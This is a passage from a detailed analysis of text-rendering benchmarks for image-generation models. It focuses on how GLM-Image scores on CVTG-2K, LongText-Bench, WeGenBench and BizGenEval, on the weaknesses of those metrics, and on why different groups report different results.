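For someone who has to print the image, separate figures for word accuracy and error-free images are more useful than an overall score. ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 had the best English text score in the original comparison, 0.865. On prompts of more than 60 words, it got 69% of the words right, but only 11% of its images had no text errors.

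Of the three tests, the reasoning part comes closest to testing knowledge. Its 225 prompts cover six school subjects and common sense. One asks for a diagram of the movements in plate tectonics, with a few hints such as "subduction zones". GPT-4o writes a text answer, and LLM2CLIP, a relative of CLIP, then measures how similar the picture is to that answer.

Such a score is hard to interpret because it is not the share of facts an image gets right. GPT-4o's image generator came first with 0.345, while Stable Diffusion 1.5, which can barely write a legible word, got 0.207. A diagram with every arrow reversed could well be almost as similar to the written answer as a correct one. GPT-4o also supplied the answers used to score its own image generator, and any mistakes in those answers affect the scores. *OneIG-Bench* reports that its rankings agree closely with human judgements, but acknowledges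 that better methods may exist.

The reasoning score also has little influence on the overall score. Across the 22 systems in the original English comparison, reasoning scores ranged from 0.139 to 0.345, while text scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.865. Because the mean weights both equally, a model can raise its overall score much more through its text score than through its reasoning score.

### What a perfect score can hide

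If the recipe card shows "Eggs 3" beside the sugar and "Sugar 120g" beside the eggs, word accuracy and NED are both still 1, because every requested word is there. CVTG-2K's data files record which object should carry each text, but neither formula uses that information. The formulas also don't account for a heading squeezed into a corner or two captions of clashing sizes, as long as the reader can make out the words.

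Word accuracy and NED also don't penalize invented text, which Tai and colleagues name as one of the three main failures in this kind of picture, alongside misspelling and omission. When they trained TextCrafter by reinforcement learning, they cut the reward once the text exceeded one and a half times the requested length, because a model rewarded for every requested word that OCR finds can learn to cover the picture with text. Zhipu also used OCR rewards to train GLM-Image, and a high CVTG-2K score can't show whether the model learned to do this. OneIG-Bench counts superfluous letters as edits, but its formula multiplies the edits by the share of wrong words, so the penalty shrinks as spelling improves.

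Scoring that compares an image only with its prompt misses false content, such as the misplaced "evaporation" in the water-cycle diagram. Catching such errors requires questions about the particular image, which the Microsoft-led test of slides, charts and scientific figures uses.

The software that reads the text can also make mistakes. OCR may misread correct lettering in an ornate font, while a vision-language model may correct a misspelling, as *UltraText Bench* (2026) notes in its review of earlier tests. For example, a vision-language model might well transcribe "Rasberry" as "Raspberry", and the image would then get full marks. Scores on CVTG-2K, which uses OCR, are therefore more likely to be too low, and scores on LongText-Bench, which uses a vision-language model, are more likely to be too high.

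Lenient scoring is a bigger risk for Chinese text. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a paper from Tencent's WeChat team about its own image model, found that open vision-language models are relatively weak at noticing malformed characters, especially Chinese ones. The team trained a separate model to detect missing or extra strokes. LongText-Bench has no such check, so it may count a Chinese character with a missing stroke as correct.

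Training can also fit a model to the quirks of the program that reads its text. Tai and colleagues took their rewards from PaddleOCR, the same family of programs as CVTG-2K's reader, so TextCrafter's word accuracy of 0.940 may be partly due to lettering that suits this software. The same would apply to GLM-Image or any other model if its makers used a similar reader for training.

### The Boogu-Image objection and a denser test

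*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the technical report on a family of open image models, criticizes LongText-Bench for measuring whether characters are correct in fairly short passages, of fewer than 100 characters, while overlooking visible flaws in dense layouts. The report also says the leading models score so close together, mostly between 0.96 and 0.99, that the test can hardly separate them.

The figure of 100 characters fits the Chinese half, but the English half averages 158. That is still only about two sentences, far less than a full slide or a page of a report. The complaint about visible flaws is more persuasive because it counts against one of the team's own products. The fast Turbo version of Boogu-Image left noticeable defects in dense text and the slower Base version did not, yet both averaged 0.961.

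UltraText Bench, which appeared in October 2026, requires far more text in each image. Its 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, cover 24 kinds of scene, including receipts, newspapers, forms, dashboards and infographics. Each prompt specifies 4 to 12 blocks of text, and the total averages 944 characters. The hardest English prompts average 2,387 characters.

The judge is Q-Judger, a vision-language model that receives the picture together with a list of every requested text, its rough position and the surface it belongs on. It rates six things from 0 to 100: accuracy, completeness, readability, position, layout, and how naturally the text fits the scene. *UltraText Bench* combines these as

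composite = 0.60 × fidelity + 0.30 × readability + 0.05 × spatial quality + 0.05 × scene fit,

where fidelity is the mean of accuracy and completeness, and spatial quality is the mean of position and layout.

The test covers 24 model configurations but not GLM-Image. Its results still show that a LongText-Bench score is a poor predictor of how well a model renders dense text. The table compares the LongText-Bench averages listed in *Boogu-Image-0.1* with the composite scores from *UltraText Bench*.

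| Model | LongText-Bench, average of both languages | UltraText Bench composite |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image | 0.979 | 45.56 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.961 | 99.35 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base | 0.961 | 77.89 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.961 | 67.96 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo | 0.961 | 67.79 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.945 | 41.27 |

Four models with identical LongText-Bench averages are more than 30 points apart on the denser test, and the model with the highest average comes second to last. The two Boogu versions differ by 10 points in the direction their makers described. GLM-Image's LongText-Bench average falls in the same narrow range, so its score on the denser test could be almost anywhere in the range shown in the right-hand column. The amount of text seems to matter a great deal. Qwen-Image-2512's English composite fell from 86.50 on the easiest prompts to 42.86 on the hardest, though the hardest also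 have about twice as many blocks of text.

UltraText Bench also has weaknesses. Its scores are the opinions of one model, Q-Judger, rather than counts of correct characters. Q-Judger gave one picture zero for accuracy and completeness although some of the requested text was visible, and gave another full marks despite degraded small letters. Ten people helped check the ratings, but *UltraText Bench* gives no figures for how often they agreed with Q-Judger. Position is now one of the criteria, but it has so little weight that a picture with zero for position and full marks for everything else would still get a composite of 97.5.

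## What text scores did GLM-Image get, and do other groups get the same?

In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-Image wrote 91% of the requested words correctly on CVTG-2K, the best result in the company's table. A team at Tencent that makes a rival model later reported 89%, ahead of every other model that appears in both sets of results. The two sets differ more on long English passages. Among the open models in both, GLM-Image ranks second in Zhipu's results and last in Tencent's. It holds up better on long Chinese passages, and it also leads the open models on a short-text test published five months after its release.

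### Zhipu's results on short texts

Zhipu's repository page, *GLM-Image*, lists the three CVTG-2K measures for nine models. These six matter most here:

| Model | Word accuracy | NED | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | 0.9116 | 0.9557 | 0.7877 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.8990 | 0.9483 | 0.8069 |
| Z-Image | 0.8671 | 0.9367 | 0.7969 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.8604 | 0.9290 | 0.7819 |
| GPT Image 1, high quality | 0.8569 | 0.9478 | 0.7982 |
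| Nano Banana Pro | 0.7788 | 0.8754 | 0.7372 |

The test has about 16,200 requested words, so GLM-Image got roughly 1,430 wrong, a third fewer than Z-Image, the next-best open model. Its lead over Seedream 4.5 is much smaller, about 200 words. If errors on different words were independent, this lead would be about twice the margin of error for a difference between two models. But errors cluster in the harder pictures, so the actual margin of error is larger.

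NED adds some information about the mistakes. Under the published formula a correct word scores 1, so the whole shortfall in NED comes from the wrong words, and the average loss per wrong word is

(1 − NED) / (1 − word accuracy).

For GLM-Image, this ratio is 0.0443 / 0.0884, or 0.50. Writing "Rasberry" for "Raspberry" would lose only 0.11, so many of GLM-Image's errors must be worse than a single wrong letter, such as missing or badly garbled words. The ratio is 0.36 for GPT Image 1, which gets more words wrong than Seedream 4.5. But its wrong words are closer to the correct ones, so the two models have nearly the same NED.

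GLM-Image does less well on CLIPScore, which measures how well the whole picture fits the prompt. Six of the nine models score at least 0.009 higher, including Seedream 4.5 and the original Qwen-Image. The gaps are small and CLIPScore is a crude measure, but GLM-Image also trails Qwen-Image in Zhipu's general tests.

Zhipu's technical blog breaks down word accuracy by the number of separate texts in the picture. GLM-Image scored 0.9103 with two texts, 0.9209 with three, 0.9169 with four and 0.8975 with five. The survey mentioned earlier found that every system gets worse as texts are added. GLM-Image does too from three onwards, but only by about two points. The glyph encoder gives the decoder a list of spellings without positions, which is a weakness in the design. If the decoder often lost track of items on the list, some should go missing as the list grows, so the small drop is mildly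 reassuring. However, CVTG-2K wouldn't detect swapped texts, because it doesn't check where a word appears. Five short texts are also far fewer than the sixteen on Zhipu's recipe card.

The 13-point lead over Nano Banana Pro is the most striking gap in the table, but it probably tells us the least about how well the models render text. Nano Banana Pro scores 0.981 on long English passages there, higher than GLM-Image. A model that can write whole paragraphs almost perfectly is unlikely to misspell more than a fifth of the short, common words in CVTG-2K. Its low score may instead come from ornate lettering that the OCR program misreads, or from Google's service rewording the request before drawing it. Zhipu doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

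### Longer passages, and an error in the documentation

On LongText-Bench, GLM-Image is close to the top but not at it.

| Model | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| GLM-Image | 0.952 | 0.979 | 0.966 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.981 | 0.949 | 0.965 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Z-Image | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
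| GPT Image 1, high quality | 0.956 | 0.619 | 0.788 |

In English, GLM-Image scores 0.048 below a perfect 1 and Seedream 4.5 scores 0.011 below, so GLM-Image's shortfall is more than four times as large. In Chinese, the shortfalls are much closer, at 0.021 for GLM-Image and 0.013 for Seedream 4.5.

Zhipu's documentation page, *GLM-Image*, reports scores of 0.9524 in English and 0.9788 in Chinese, and says that GLM-Image ranked first among open models with them. This is true for Chinese but not for English, where Qwen-Image-2512 scored 0.9561 in Zhipu's own results and GLM-Image came second. The claim may have come from the average score, on which GLM-Image leads the open models. The English difference of 0.0037 over 160 prompts is too small to show that either model writes better English.

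Some web pages give GLM-Image's English score as 0.9557, but that is its NED on CVTG-2K, which Zhipu's documentation reports one paragraph before the English score. An English score of 0.9557 would still have put GLM-Image just behind Qwen-Image-2512.

### The text part of OneIG-Bench

Zhipu's technical blog reports that GLM-Image scored 0.969 in English and 0.976 in Chinese on the text part of OneIG-Bench, and several other open models score higher. Zhipu doesn't mention this part of the test when it claims first place in text rendering.

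The ranking is somewhat informative, but the formula is lenient. A model could score 0.969 in English with 10 edits needed per picture, half the words right and 38% of pictures free of mistakes, since 1 − (10 × 0.62 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.969. Many better combinations would give the same score.

### Lower scores from Tencent

*WeLM-Image*, a paper from Tencent's WeChat team, lists GLM-Image's scores on CVTG-2K as 0.886 for word accuracy, 0.943 for NED and 0.791 for CLIPScore. On LongText-Bench, it lists 0.912 in English and 0.972 in Chinese.

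The team almost certainly ran GLM-Image itself, although the paper does not say so. None of these figures matches Zhipu's, and the paper also has GLM-Image scores on tests that Zhipu's results don't include, such as GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The team may still have copied some other models' scores from Zhipu. Nano Banana Pro's word accuracy and NED, 0.779 and 0.875, match Zhipu's to three decimal places, although its CLIPScore and both LongText-Bench scores differ.

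The settings for GLM-Image's text tests are largely unknown. The team doesn't give the image size, random seed or text-reading program, though it describes the hardware, software versions and number of runs for its speed measurements. It labels the versions of other models that used prompt rewriting or a reasoning step. GLM-Image has no such label, so the team probably gave it the prompts unchanged.

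The fall from 0.912 to 0.886 means about 400 more wrong words. If errors were independent, the share of pictures with eight words and no mistakes would drop from about 48% to about 38%. Scores for the other open models that both groups list make it easier to judge whether GLM-Image or the test conditions are responsible. This table gives Zhipu's figure first and the WeChat team's second. Z-Image-Turbo is a faster version of Z-Image.

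| Model | CVTG-2K word accuracy | LongText-Bench, English | LongText-Bench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | 0.912 → 0.886 | 0.952 → 0.912 | 0.979 → 0.972 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.860 → 0.835 | 0.956 → 0.946 | 0.965 → 0.961 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.859 → 0.846 | 0.917 → 0.920 | 0.926 → 0.935 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.829 → 0.834 | 0.943 → 0.936 | 0.946 → 0.932 |

On CVTG-2K, Qwen-Image-2512's score fell as much as GLM-Image's, and Z-Image-Turbo's fell half as much. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from how the WeChat team ran the test, and there is little sign that Zhipu inflated its own model's score in particular. GLM-Image still leads the next model in the table by 4 points, compared with 5 in Zhipu's results. A few models released after January score higher in the WeChat team's comparison.

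On the English half of LongText-Bench, however, GLM-Image lost 4 points while the other three moved by a point or less, and it fell from second of the four to last. Of the 16 open versions that the WeChat team lists, only one has a lower English score. In Chinese, GLM-Image has the highest score of the 16, although several others are within a thousandth or two. These results from a competitor, which had no reason to favor GLM-Image, support Zhipu's claim to lead the open models on long Chinese text, but its claim about English looks weaker than it did on Zhipu's own figures.

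The paper also gives GLM-Image 0.958 on the text part of OneIG-Bench, which puts it eighth of the 16. Qwen-Image-2512 is first with 0.986. The paper doesn't name a language for these scores.

### Repeated numbers

Many later papers print scores for rival models that their teams didn't measure, so a figure appearing in several papers is weak evidence that it is right. *Mage-Flow*'s scores for Nano Banana Pro are a likely example. *Boogu-Image-0.1* lists the same LongText-Bench averages as Zhipu, 0.945 for Qwen-Image and 0.961 for Qwen-Image-2512, while the WeChat team got 0.934 and 0.954. For Qwen-Image-Bench, the Boogu team says it took the results of all other models, including GLM-Image, from the paper that introduced the test.

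Copying scores saves computing time and is legitimate when the source is clear. But if Zhipu made an error or used favourable settings, every copy has the same flaw. Exact agreement is usually a sign of copying. On CVTG-2K, a change of 0.0001 in word accuracy corresponds to fewer than two words out of 16,200, so a model that samples at random would rarely score exactly 0.9116 twice.

The Boogu team also warns that prompts from older public tests may end up in the training data of newer models, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench were both public in 2025. Zhipu has not disclosed GLM-Image's training data, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

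### A newer test with 2,000 text prompts

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem because it was published in June, five months after GLM-Image came out. Half of its 4,000 prompts are about text, 1,000 in Chinese and 1,000 in English. They cover ten kinds of scene, including posters, product advertisements, interface screens, certificates and popular-science diagrams. Most of the texts are short. The average English prompt includes 22 characters of text to render, or 3.6 words, about half as much as in CVTG-2K.

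The team used the official default settings for every open model. To read the pictures it used both ordinary OCR and TextPecker, a vision-language model that its makers trained to notice malformed characters instead of silently correcting them. Its measures include:

- edit similarity, which joins the requested strings in the order that fits best and compares the result with all the text OCR finds;
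- exact strings, the share of requested strings that appear without any error;
- readability, the share of characters in the picture that are legible, whether or not anyone asked for them;
- precision, the share of characters in the picture that belong to the request, and recall, the share of requested characters that appear.

F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high. The table gives the TextPecker version of all three scores.

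| Model | Edit similarity | Exact strings | Readability | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GLM-Image | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ERNIE-Image-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
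| GPT Image 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Z-Image | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

GLM-Image leads the 15 open versions in the test on all of these measures except exact strings, where it ties for first. It is slightly behind Seedream 4.5, the best of the three closed models. These results are the strongest outside support for Zhipu's claim about text rendering, because the prompts are new and the settings are known.

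OCR rewards may have taught GLM-Image to add extra words to its pictures, which CVTG-2K would not detect. In this test, GLM-Image's precision was 0.75, tied with Seedream 4.5 for the highest, which is good evidence that it doesn't add extra words more than its rivals do.

Nearly all of GLM-Image's lead over the latest closed models comes from adding less text that the prompt didn't ask for. GPT Image 2 draws almost as many of the requested characters as GLM-Image (0.85 against 0.88) and gets slightly more strings exactly right. It scores far lower on F1 because much of the text in its pictures was not in the prompt, so the F1 scores don't show that GLM-Image spells better. Liang and colleagues attribute the extra text to automatic prompt rewriting, which they say is especially common in the closed services. Extra words are a fault on a product label, but a user might want a few plausible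 additional dishes on a restaurant menu.

The 91% on CVTG-2K makes GLM-Image look more accurate than the exact-string column does. Even on these short texts, 44% of the strings it had to write were scored as wrong. The true error rate is probably lower, because OCR sometimes splits a single line in two, and the measure then counts the string as wrong.

GLM-Image renders several difficult kinds of lettering well. It scored between 0.79 and 0.81, on a scale that averages F1 and edit similarity, for handwriting, complex layouts, artistic lettering and pictures that mix Chinese with English. Its scores on the last three were close to Seedream 4.5's. In one example, it produced a multi-line handwritten letter of commendation on a clipboard, while FLUX.2-dev, another open model, produced scribbles from the same prompt. Small type on crowded screens is harder, and no model in the test scored above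 0.55 on F1 for English interface screens.

In the other half of the test, which covers general pictures, skill with text was a poor guide to the rest of the image. GLM-Image scored 0.86, the lowest of all 18 versions, on a checklist of whether each thing in the prompt was present and correct. When asked for a concrete sneaker beside one made of neon-orange yarn, it mixed up the two materials. On a poster or diagram, this kind of mistake could leave correctly spelled labels beside the wrong objects.

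These results are independent of Zhipu but not of the WeChat team. Liang and most of the co-authors work for Weixin, the Chinese name of WeChat, and six of the nine are also listed as contributors to *WeLM-Image*. That paper repeats all of GLM-Image's text scores from the June test unchanged. The two papers report different tests by overlapping groups, so a fault in how they ran GLM-Image could affect both.

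### Why two runs can differ

GLM-Image's generator draws its codes partly at random, at a default temperature of 0.9. A lower temperature makes the most probable codes more likely to be drawn. The generator raises each probability to the power 1/0.9 and rescales, so two codes with probabilities of 60% and 40% change only slightly, to 61% and 39%. *GLM-Image*, the repository page, warns that higher temperatures make the output less stable.

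Chance affects an average over thousands of pictures much less than it affects a single picture. Suppose the share of correct words for a given prompt typically varied by 0.2 between attempts, which is a high estimate for a model that gets nine words in ten right. Two full runs of CVTG-2K would then rarely differ by more than 0.012. Two runs of the English half of LongText-Bench, which has four pictures for each of 160 prompts, would rarely differ by more than about 0.022. The observed gaps, 0.026 and 0.040, are larger, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them.

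Neither Zhipu's documentation nor the repository page gives the image size that Zhipu used for its scores. The documentation recommends 1,280 by 1,280 pixels for square pictures, while many tests use 1,024 by 1,024. GLM-Image's plan has 1,600 tokens at the larger size and 1,024 at the smaller. A line of type that takes up 2% of the picture's height would be about 26 pixels high at the larger size and 20 at the smaller.

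Outside groups have a reason to choose smaller pictures, which take less time to generate. According to the repository page, a 1,024 by 1,024 picture takes 64 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a high-end data-centre chip, and a 2,048 by 2,048 picture takes 253 seconds. Generating the 2,000 pictures for CVTG-2K one at a time would take about 36 hours at the smaller size and 140 at the larger. A lower resolution in the WeChat team's run would also fit the pattern of its results, because the English passages in LongText-Bench have more characters than the Chinese ones and so need smaller type.

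**Quotation marks.** The published code mistakes some apostrophes for closing quotation marks. This could affect only English, because long English passages are full of words like "don't" and "it's", while Chinese doesn't use apostrophes. If the WeChat team ran that code on prompts with straight single quotation marks, GLM-Image could have lost several points in English and hardly any in Chinese. Nobody has tested this, but running the same prompts with double quotation marks would be an easy test.

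**Prompt rewriting.** Zhipu recommends having GLM-4.7 expand prompts but doesn't say whether it did this for its own tests. Results for Baidu's ERNIE-Image-Turbo and the smaller-step "Distil" release of HunyuanImage-3.0, from another team at Tencent, show that the effect depends on the test. The first number in each cell is without rewriting or reasoning, and the second is with it.

| Model | CVTG-2K word accuracy, *WeLM-Image* | F1 on 2,000 text prompts, Liang and colleagues |
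|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Image-Turbo | 0.852 → 0.857 | 0.75 → 0.65 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 0.743 → 0.857 | 0.70 → 0.63 |

On CVTG-2K, which ignores extra text, rewriting the prompts barely changed one model's score and raised the other's by 11 points. On the newer test, rewriting lowered both models' scores because it led them to draw words that nobody had requested. ERNIE-Image-Turbo's recall stayed at 0.86 while its precision fell from 0.71 to 0.61. If Zhipu rewrote the CVTG-2K prompts and the WeChat team didn't, that could explain some of the gap between 0.912 and 0.886. GLM-Image's high precision on the newer test may also depend on running it without the rewriting that Zhipu recommends.

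Liang and colleagues scored the same pictures with TextPecker and with ordinary OCR, so any difference in scores comes from the software used to read the text. GLM-Image's F1 was 0.78 with TextPecker and 0.79 with OCR, while Qwen-Image-2512's was 0.59 and 0.68. GLM-Image's lead was therefore 19 points with TextPecker and 11 with OCR. The two programs' scores differ mostly because of badly formed characters, which OCR often accepts and TextPecker is meant to reject. GLM-Image scores almost as high with TextPecker as with OCR, so its high scores don't appear to depend on software that overlooks missing or extra strokes.

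## How well does it make slides, charts and other dense documents?

GLM-Image does badly on BizGenEval, the main public test of dense documents. It usually puts the parts of a slide, web page or poster in roughly the right places, but it rarely gets enough of the text right to score points, and its charts and scientific figures score almost zero. Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, two open models that GLM-Image beats on short texts, do far better.

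### How BizGenEval works

*BizGenEval* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a test by a team from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, covers slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. It examines four abilities in each: layout (the position and order of the parts), attributes (colours, shapes, icons and counts), text (exact wording) and knowledge (facts that the prompt leaves out). Each of the 20 combinations of document type and ability has 20 prompts, for a total of 400.

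For layout, attributes and text, the team collected 1,819 real designs and kept 300. A vision-language model listed the components of each design and turned them into instructions, usually 200 to 1,400 tokens long. One prompt is for an infographic titled "6 REASONS TO GET UP EARLY", with a heading and a paragraph for each reason. The paragraph about concentration has 166 characters, which is four times the total text to be rendered for an average CVTG-2K prompt and slightly more than for an average English prompt in LongText-Bench.

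The 100 knowledge prompts are shorter, at about 100 to 200 tokens. One asks for a six-panel figure about a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that detects 99% of cases but also flags 5% of healthy people. The model has to show the probability that someone who tests positive is ill. The prompt gives no answer, which is

0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.04995) ≈ 1.9%.

Every prompt comes with 20 yes-or-no questions, ten easy and ten hard. The easy ones mostly cover the basic layout, prominent features and more obvious text. The hard ones cover details, and the answer can depend on a single hyphen. Many questions also check that text is in the right place, such as whether the heading of the upper-right panel reads exactly "More time for yourself". Swapping headings therefore lowers the score, unlike on CVTG-2K.

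Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, answers all 20 questions about each picture at once. Li and colleagues tested 26 image models this way, 10 closed and 16 open, using the default settings in each model's documentation.

### GLM-Image's scores

GLM-Image came 18th of the 26 models and ninth of the 16 open ones. The table gives the score on hard questions first, then on easy questions, both out of 100.

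| Ability | GLM-Image | Qwen-Image-2512 | Z-Image | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5.4 / 43.2 | 22.2 / 70.6 | 26.8 / 69.2 | 72.2 / 91.2 |
| Attributes | 0.0 / 13.4 | 1.2 / 47.8 | 2.6 / 47.6 | 65.6 / 92.2 |
| Text | 0.2 / 4.4 | 1.8 / 39.2 | 2.8 / 45.0 | 86.4 / 95.0 |
| Knowledge | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 13.2 | 82.6 / 96.2 |
| Average | 1.4 / 15.3 | 6.3 / 41.0 | 8.2 / 43.8 | 76.7 / 93.7 |

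Nano Banana Pro ranks first of these four models here and GLM-Image last, the reverse of their places in Zhipu's CVTG-2K results. The hard text questions are not very informative about GLM-Image, because no open model scored above 10.2 on them. The easy ones are more informative, since Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512 score around 40 and GLM-Image scores 4.4.

On easy questions, GLM-Image scored 27.3 for web pages, 24.8 for posters and 22.8 for slides, but only 1.5 for scientific figures and 0.5 for charts. On hard questions, it scored zero for both charts and scientific figures. Charts are difficult for most models because each number has to be in a particular place. For one prompt, models had to draw five markers labelled 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12. Nano Banana Pro drew them correctly, one of OpenAI's models labelled all five "12", and Qwen-Image-2512 left the numbers out.

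### What a score near zero means

The scoring rule makes weak results look even weaker. For each set of ten questions,

score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of wrong answers).

Seven right answers out of ten give a score of 0.4, and five give zero. An image with half its easy text questions answered correctly therefore scores the same as an illegible page, and GLM-Image's 4.4 is not the percentage of its text that was correct.

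The published averages imply that GLM-Image got between 5% and 52% of the easy text questions right, depending on how the right answers were spread across the pictures. A hundred prompts test text, and each picture can earn at most one point, so an average of 4.4 out of 100 means the pictures earned 4.4 points in total. Points come in steps of 0.2, so at most 22 pictures got more than half of their easy questions right. The other 78 or more scored zero, which means each got between zero and five right.

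If every question had the same chance of being answered correctly, independently of the others, a score of 4.4 would correspond to about 40% correct answers, and Z-Image's 45.0 to about 72%. These figures are rough because real answers are not independent, but a tenfold gap in scores could still come from a less than twofold gap in correct answers.

*IGenBench* (2026) scores infographics by the share of questions a model gets right, without a penalty. GLM-Image was not among the ten models it tested, which averaged 39%. *SenseNova-U1* (2026), a paper about another open image model, lists a score of 36% for the original Qwen-Image, but only 1% of Qwen-Image's infographics passed every check. On BizGenEval, Qwen-Image scores 2.8 and 23.8 on the two sets of questions. The prompts differ, but some of the gap probably comes from BizGenEval's penalty.

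By the same arithmetic, GLM-Image lays out slides, web pages and posters fairly well. Its 160 charts and scientific figures earned only 1.6 points on easy questions across all four abilities, so nearly all of its 43.2 layout points must have come from the 60 slides, web pages and posters that test layout. Those 60 averaged between 69 and 72, equivalent to one or two mistakes in ten questions on a typical picture. GLM-Image can arrange the main blocks of an ordinary page, but it mostly fails on the finer positions in the hard questions.

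The penalty applies to every model, so it cannot explain why GLM-Image ranks below Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512.

### How reliable is the judge?

Li and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with those of 59 people who had experience in design or reading data. They excluded nine who failed simple control questions, which left 500 answers. Gemini and the human participants agreed on 90.88% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, was 0.77. It is

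κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, here about 60%. The judge was also stable. When it graded GPT Image 1.5 three times, the average moved by no more than 1.2 points.

The check covered three closed models (Seedream 5.0, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro) and two open ones (Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512), but not GLM-Image. So Gemini may be less accurate on pictures like GLM-Image's, for example if it is unusually strict about slightly malformed letters. But ordinary judging errors are too rare to account for the gap. Correcting one wrong verdict can raise a picture's score by at most 0.2, so GLM-Image would match Z-Image's easy text score only if Gemini had wrongly rejected at least 203 of the 1,000 answers. Even if every mistake went against GLM-Image, that would be more than twice Gemini's overall rate of disagreement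 with people.

### Longer and more exact text

Li and colleagues do not analyse GLM-Image's errors, so any explanation of why it ranks first on CVTG-2K but lower on BizGenEval is partly conjecture. The clearest documented difference between the tests is that BizGenEval often requires a whole passage without a mistake. The paragraph about concentration has 31 words. If a model had a 0.91 probability of writing each word correctly, independently of the others, it would get the whole paragraph right about 5% of the time (0.91³¹ ≈ 0.05). A model can therefore have a word accuracy of 91% and a hard text score near zero.

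GLM-Image's competitors also do worse with larger amounts of text. In *UltraText Bench*, the base version of Z-Image scored 82.92 on English prompts averaging 490 characters, 67.54 at 1,023 characters and 26.34 at 2,387. The number of separate blocks also rises, from about five to nine, so text length may not be the only cause of the drop.

Neither point explains why GLM-Image does worse than Z-Image, whose word accuracy on short texts is lower. For that to happen, GLM-Image's text would have to deteriorate faster than Z-Image's as passages get longer. There is some sign of this in English, where GLM-Image ranks lower among the open models on LongText-Bench than on CVTG-2K, but the three tests differ in many ways besides text length.

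### Prompt rewriting

BizGenEval probably didn't use the prompt rewriting that Zhipu's repository page, *GLM-Image*, recommends. The test's code repository, Microsoft's *BizGenEval* (2026), describes generating images directly from the test's prompts and lists no rewriting step.

*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) reports how rewriting affects another open model's scores on the same test. The table again lists hard scores before easy scores.

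| Ability | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 78.1 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 92.3 |
| Attributes | 55.9 / 80.0 | 66.5 / 86.9 |
| Text | 66.6 / 86.1 | 67.4 / 86.5 |
| Knowledge | 4.8 / 23.4 | 72.0 / 87.9 |

Rewriting the prompts greatly raised the knowledge scores but barely changed the text scores, probably because the text prompts already contain every word to draw, while the knowledge prompts leave out facts the image needs. A lack of rewriting could therefore explain much of GLM-Image's near-zero knowledge score, but probably little of its text score.

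Human preferences show the same pattern. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people compared posters, infographics and interface designs that one model had made from different versions of the same requests. Images from short requests had a rating of 1,082 on the Elo scale, which chess also uses. Expanding those requests automatically raised the rating to 1,541, equivalent to winning about 93% of direct comparisons with the images from short requests. Images from prompts that were already detailed scored 1,509 without expansion, so most of the benefit seems to come from having details in the prompt, whether they were there from the start or added automatically.

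The choice of language model matters too. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plans the work and directs an image generator. With the same image generator, the system scored 64.7 on BizGenEval with one of Nvidia's Nemotron models as the planner and 86.0 with OpenAI's GPT-6. GLM-Image might therefore improve a good deal with a strong planner, at least on knowledge. The Nemotron results don't include a separate score for text.

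### Quotation marks

GLM-Image's glyph encoder receives only text in quotation marks, and the published code sometimes mistakes apostrophes for quotation marks. Rewriting the prompt might fix this problem or make it worse. The prompt about the disease test contains "Bayes'" three times. If the data file uses straight apostrophes, as the printed prompt does, the code would treat everything between the first two as a quotation. The glyph encoder would then receive the rest of the title, the whole problem statement and the instructions for the first panel as text to draw.

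Most text prompts seem safer because they put the wording in double quotation marks. That keeps the requested strings intact, but apostrophes in words like "You're" could still pair up and add stray passages. Li and colleagues do not report what the glyph encoder received, so this is conjecture. Running the same prompts without apostrophes would be an easy test.

This could explain why the layouts are decent but the text is very poor, since the generator lays out the page from the full prompt and only the decoder depends on the quotations. But there are other possible causes. HunyuanImage-2.1, another open model, has an even larger gap, scoring 68.4 on easy layout questions and 1.4 on easy text questions.

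### A decoder without the prompt

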